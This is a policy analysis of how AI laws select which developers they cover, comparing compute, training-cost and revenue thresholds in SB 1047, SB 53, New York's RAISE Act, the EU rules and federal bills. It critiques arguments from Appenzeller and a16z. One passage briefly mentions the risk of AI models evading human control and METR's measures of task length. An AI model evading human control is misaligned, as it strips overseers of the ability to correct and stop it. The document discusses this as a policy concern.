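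In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU's rule, the revoked executive order and Britain's voluntary code and found that none of them attached any duty to inference after release. He concludes that training thresholds remain a useful first screen but are not enough on their own, which is close to Heim and Koessler's original position.

Appenzeller does not mention inference in the conversation, though it supports his argument more than the rocket model does. It means that a general-purpose model, and not only a narrow specialist, could stay below the threshold and still match the models above it. For now this makes the threshold only somewhat less effective, because the compute used to train leading models is still growing about fivefold a year. The leading companies will cross the threshold anyway, and the models it misses are more likely to come from companies slightly behind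 them.

### Appenzeller's doubts about the danger itself

Appenzeller's claim that there is "no clear threat model" partly describes public debate, in which people worry about very different things. SB 1047 and the executive order were more specific. SB 1047 defined critical harms, and the executive order named three dangers: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. Appenzeller can still doubt that these are likely.

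He adds that blocking American models would achieve little, because anyone can download capable ones from China or from the French company Mistral, and "bad guys don't tend to follow rules". This is a serious problem for any national law on AI development, whether its threshold is based on compute, cost or revenue. The EU reduces the problem somewhat by applying its rules to every provider that offers a model on its market, wherever the provider is based, but a criminal can still download the parameters. Ord points out that a downloaded model is less useful to someone who cannot afford the inference compute it needs to perform well.

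Appenzeller argued in 2025, when discussing AI escaping human control, that models needed constant supervision. He said they could work alone for "a couple of minutes or a couple of hours on very simple tasks" and were "light years away" from acting on their own. The evaluation group METR tracks something similar, which it calls a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours for the public models of late 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

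So Appenzeller's description was fair when he gave it, but "light years" overstated the distance. METR finds that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Its tasks are mostly in software, and a model that succeeds half the time still needs supervision. But someone who dismisses a danger because models can't yet work for long needs a reason to expect that limit to last.

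His argument about weapons depends on a stronger claim, that models "can't really innovate". He calls them echoes of the past that play back what people have written, so anything a model can explain clearly is already somewhere on the internet. That claim is now false. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, until then a famous open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Nobody could have found the proof with a Google search, because it uses a construction that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, described as completely new.

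The proof removes the reason Appenzeller gave for thinking that no model could design a working biological weapon. It doesn't show that a model could, because a proof is easier to check than a pathogen, and making a weapon also takes laboratory skill and materials. His argument had a gap even before the proof, since a model might help a non-expert without inventing anything, by gathering scattered facts, explaining them and correcting mistakes.

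The evidence from 2026 does not refute Appenzeller's technical objections. It does not show that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and if their new abilities come partly from inference, training compute may be a worse guide to danger than it was in 2023. But now that models can do long tasks and produce new ideas, missing a dangerous one matters more, and requiring a closer look at a few harmless ones is easier to justify. If large models posed no real danger, a crude filter would have nothing to find, and even a short report would be wasted effort.

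## Startups, revenue and the tests lawmakers have chosen

Appenzeller expects compute and cost thresholds to catch small companies because an AI startup can have a lot of money long before it has much of an organization. In the a16z conversation, he says that "a couple of PhD students" sometimes raise more than $100 million, enough to train what some people would call a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Such a team has nobody to write an impact assessment or work with an outside auditor, while Google or Meta can "hire an army of lawyers". He says some founders have decided not to expand to Europe for now because it is too complicated.

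A company with $100 million can afford a lawyer, so the burden he describes is mostly delay. He calls the competition between startups "a foot race", in which a company can lose its lead by spending weeks on paperwork. He gives no names or accounts, so this is hard to check. His firm, a16z, also stands to gain from exemptions. It wrote in an August 2024 letter to Senator Wiener about SB 1047 that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers (a16z, 2024). The firm presented this as a credential, and investors do see startups' budgets.

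### What $100 million pays for

Wiener announced SB 1047's $100 million condition at a town hall, where he said "we're not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, said it was meant for "an extraordinarily small number of companies" that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Wiener made the same point to a16z in a letter that July.

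The firm replied in August that the condition was "largely meaningless", because even early-stage AI startups routinely had higher training costs. It cited startups that had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But a company's funding may also have to cover data, salaries and several models over several years. SB 1047 counted only the cost of the computing used to train a single model, and that training also had to use more than 10^26 operations.

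Appenzeller's claim that some startups spent $100 million on training in their first year also does not show what any one model cost, because Perault had asked him about a company's total spending. He adds that any startup building a competitive large language model would spend that much, but that it would be a lot for a music model.

In their essay, Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90 percent of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run, in data preparation, software, experiments and failed attempts. They argue that many models would exceed $100 million if a law counted these earlier costs. SB 1047 did not count them, so the estimate supports Wiener's case, because a developer whose final run cost $100 million might have spent $1 billion in total.

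The estimate also gives a rough idea of what a startup with $100 million can train. If the startup spends 90 percent on earlier work, it has $10 million left for the final run. That would have bought about 10^25 operations at Clark's 2024 prices. In late 2026 it would buy two to three times as many, which is above the EU's threshold but well below the American one. If the startup spends only half on earlier work, the remaining $50 million would now buy roughly 10^26 operations. So Appenzeller is right about the EU's threshold, and his criticism increasingly holds for any rule that uses 10^26 operations alone. He is wrong about SB 1047, because its cost condition would have exempted the startup in both cases.

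In its letter, the firm also complained that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost. This was a fair criticism at the time, and lawmakers added the $10 million minimum before the final vote. The firm also misapplied the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied to developers who fine-tuned a model the bill already covered. It counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1-405B as already above the threshold and expected the number of such models to at least triple within a year, but OpenAI, Google and Meta had trained those models from scratch.

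The letter was more persuasive about the duties themselves. In the version it discussed, developers had to describe their models' risks under penalty of perjury. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell startups to list every conceivable risk, which would make the statements less informative. It also predicted that startups would have to pay outside lawyers for work that large companies could do in-house. This objection applies to any developer without a legal department, however lawmakers define the threshold.

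The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after Newsom's veto, that compute thresholds protect startups rather than hurt them. Critics of thresholds often want regulators to measure a model's dangerous abilities directly, but every new model would then need testing, which only the largest companies could afford. Compute and cost are closely correlated, so a slowly rising threshold would limit the testing to a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

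This is a good answer to Newsom, who wanted to evaluate "actual risks", but a weaker one to Appenzeller, who doesn't want regulators to test models during development. Hashim and Appenzeller agree that testing every model would be a mistake, but they disagree about whether anyone should have to test a model before release. Hashim's argument also depends on regulators raising the threshold, which the EU has not done.

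### The case for revenue

Appenzeller and Perault prefer a revenue threshold because a developer has to release a model and find customers before it earns much, and by then it has income to spend on lawyers and auditors. The threshold therefore applies once a product is on the market and does not affect research. Revenue is also easier to calculate, since even a startup that builds on someone else's model knows its own sales.

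Their essay describes a Colorado proposal's $5 million threshold as far too low, since it would cover many startups whose costs are still high. They are more comfortable with a Texas legislator's $100 billion, and they suggest borrowing the $550 billion cutoff from the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill in Congress about the market power of large online platforms. A platform could meet that cutoff through either its revenue or its market capitalization, the total value of its shares. As a revenue threshold, $550 billion would exempt nearly every company in the world. Even $100 billion would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, although they had trained 13 of the 33 models that Epoch AI counted above 10^25 operations.

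In the later conversation they discuss the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53. Appenzeller says compliance would be only "a speed bump" for most companies of that size. His counterexample is the company with tens of employees, which reached annualized revenue of $500 million after selling its product for about 15 months. Perault objects that the threshold would put that company in the same group as Google, which has more than 100,000 employees.

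SB 53 would be less strict with that company than he suggests. It counts revenue actually earned in the previous calendar year, and a company whose sales rose steadily from zero to that annual rate would have earned only about $310 million over the 15 months. The law also would not apply to the company at all unless it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, a condition neither man mentions when discussing the revenue threshold.

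The main objection to revenue is that a laboratory can train a dangerous model before it has anything to sell. Investors can fund such a laboratory for years, and a revenue threshold would exempt it however capable its model became. The a16z letter complained that SB 1047 covered developers "even if they never commercialize" their models, but a revenue test would remove that coverage. Hashim does not discuss revenue by name, but he warns that regulators can measure many of the alternatives to compute only after a model's release. That would be too late if someone stole the model before release or the company used it internally in ways that caused harm.

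Appenzeller and Perault would rather have no threshold. Perault says the most common criticism of their essay was that good laws should not need exemptions, and he agrees. They want laws against harmful uses of AI, and small companies would have to obey them too. Appenzeller's example is child sexual abuse images, which are already illegal. He says almost every site that generates images filters its output for this reason. He adds that governments have never restricted people who write databases or web servers, only certain websites that run on them.

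The example works because an image site is a business that the police can find and a court can punish. Kagan pointed out at the town hall that the catastrophes SB 1047 addressed were also already illegal, and that the law would not stop a terrorist organization from attempting one. Prosecution after a mass-casualty attack is also a poor substitute for preventing it. Regulating use is probably enough for most harms, and it avoids having to choose a number, but the case for it is weakest for the harms that compute thresholds were meant to address.

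### What lawmakers chose

California now uses both compute and revenue. In early July 2025, SB 53 covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Wiener agreed to add a revenue condition of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) for a hearing that month. Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its proposal for transparency rules. Lawmakers later raised the revenue threshold to $500 million in response to opponents, according to the committee's September 2025 analysis.

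Under the final bill, anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state government summaries of the risks from using models internally. Other frontier developers have to write a much shorter report covering details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A seven-person startup could probably write this report in an afternoon. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

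A laboratory with no revenue therefore still has some duties, but it is exempt from those that would reveal the most about its models. In particular, it doesn't have to tell the state what risks it has found in a model it uses only internally.

Earlier versions of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer. Under the final version, a state department recommends changes every year from 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The compute threshold may well go out of date, as Appenzeller predicts, but that would do less harm than under a rule with no revenue condition, because small developers that cross the threshold will only have to file the short report and meet the other lighter duties.

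New York's RAISE Act originally set its thresholds by training cost. Perault described the bill as combining thresholds of $5 million per model and $100 million in total, although the $5 million threshold applied only to models distilled from a frontier model. He objected that some cost thresholds have no time limit, so every startup that keeps training will eventually cross them. Appenzeller asked what would happen if two companies that had each spent $55 million wanted to merge. The amended law avoids these problems with a revenue threshold. From January 2027, it requires safety frameworks from large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

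Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, SB 315, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. The law requires outside audits of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. Audits are among the burdens Appenzeller says a small team cannot manage, so the definition of a large developer matters more in Illinois than in California, where lawmakers dropped a planned audit requirement from SB 53.

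In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a similar revenue test in a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It defined large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have blocked state laws on model development for three years. In July, the two representatives introduced its core provisions as the FRONTIER Act, which based developers' duties on their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

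By December the debate had moved on to stronger powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. SAFE would let officials require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit the "inputs" to development. Training compute is an obvious input, so the rules could again specify a number of operations, this time as a cap on how many a company may use. A startup covered by mistake would face a far heavier burden under rules like these than under SB 53.

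President Trump's executive order of June 2026 selects models by ability. It set up voluntary government testing of frontier models and early government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Ability is a more direct measure of danger than the number of training operations. But Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy analyst, has warned that a capability benchmark could also go out of date. SB 1047's early benchmark clause had the same weakness.

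The dispute over the number continued in October 2026, when the investor David Sacks, who had tried to stop Trump's order, attacked a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. The bill set its threshold at 10^25 operations, and Sacks wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At late-2026 prices, a training run of that size costs roughly $4 million to $5 million, which many startups can afford. His warning is therefore better founded than a16z's was about SB 1047, unless the bill also has a revenue or cost condition.

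### Regulating companies instead of models

In his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, AI policy writer Dean Ball gave a different reason for looking at the size of the company. Developers already try to use less compute because it costs money, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so. Companies generally want to grow, however, so they are less likely to stay small to avoid a rule that applies above a certain size. Ball cited the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law that treats banks differently according to how much capital they hold, though he acknowledged that such rules also distort incentives. He did not propose a company-size test for AI in that essay. He recommended updating existing laws and developing voluntary safety standards, and he was willing to keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs.

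Ball's argument favours a test of company size but doesn't require that size to mean revenue. The table applies four tests to invented developers, using late-2026 prices of $36 million to $52 million for 10^26 operations:

- A large platform earns $200 billion a year and trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations.
- A laboratory has no revenue and trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations.
- A startup earns $20 million a year and lightly fine-tunes an open-weight model that another company trained with 3 × 10^26 operations.
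- An application company earns $800 million a year and trains only small models.

| Developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100 million for one training run | Over $500 million in revenue | Compute and revenue, as in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full duties |
| Laboratory without revenue | Yes | No | No | Lighter duties |
| Startup fine-tuning an open-weight model | Only if the base model counts | Only if the base model counts | No | Lighter duties at most |
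| Application company | No | No | Yes | No duties |

A test based on revenue alone covers the application company, which has trained no large model, and exempts the laboratory. The cost test also exempts the laboratory, whose training run would cost between $54 million and $78 million. At Clark's 2024 prices, the same run would have cost about $156 million. SB 53's combination of tests handles the startup and the application company well. Its weakness is that the laboratory may have a model as capable as the platform's but must disclose much less about it.

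Lawmakers could close that gap by applying the full duties to any frontier developer whose revenue or annual spending on AI development was high enough. A spending threshold of $100 million would revive Appenzeller's complaint about small teams with large budgets, but one of $1 billion would exempt most of those teams, and a laboratory that spent that much could afford compliance staff.
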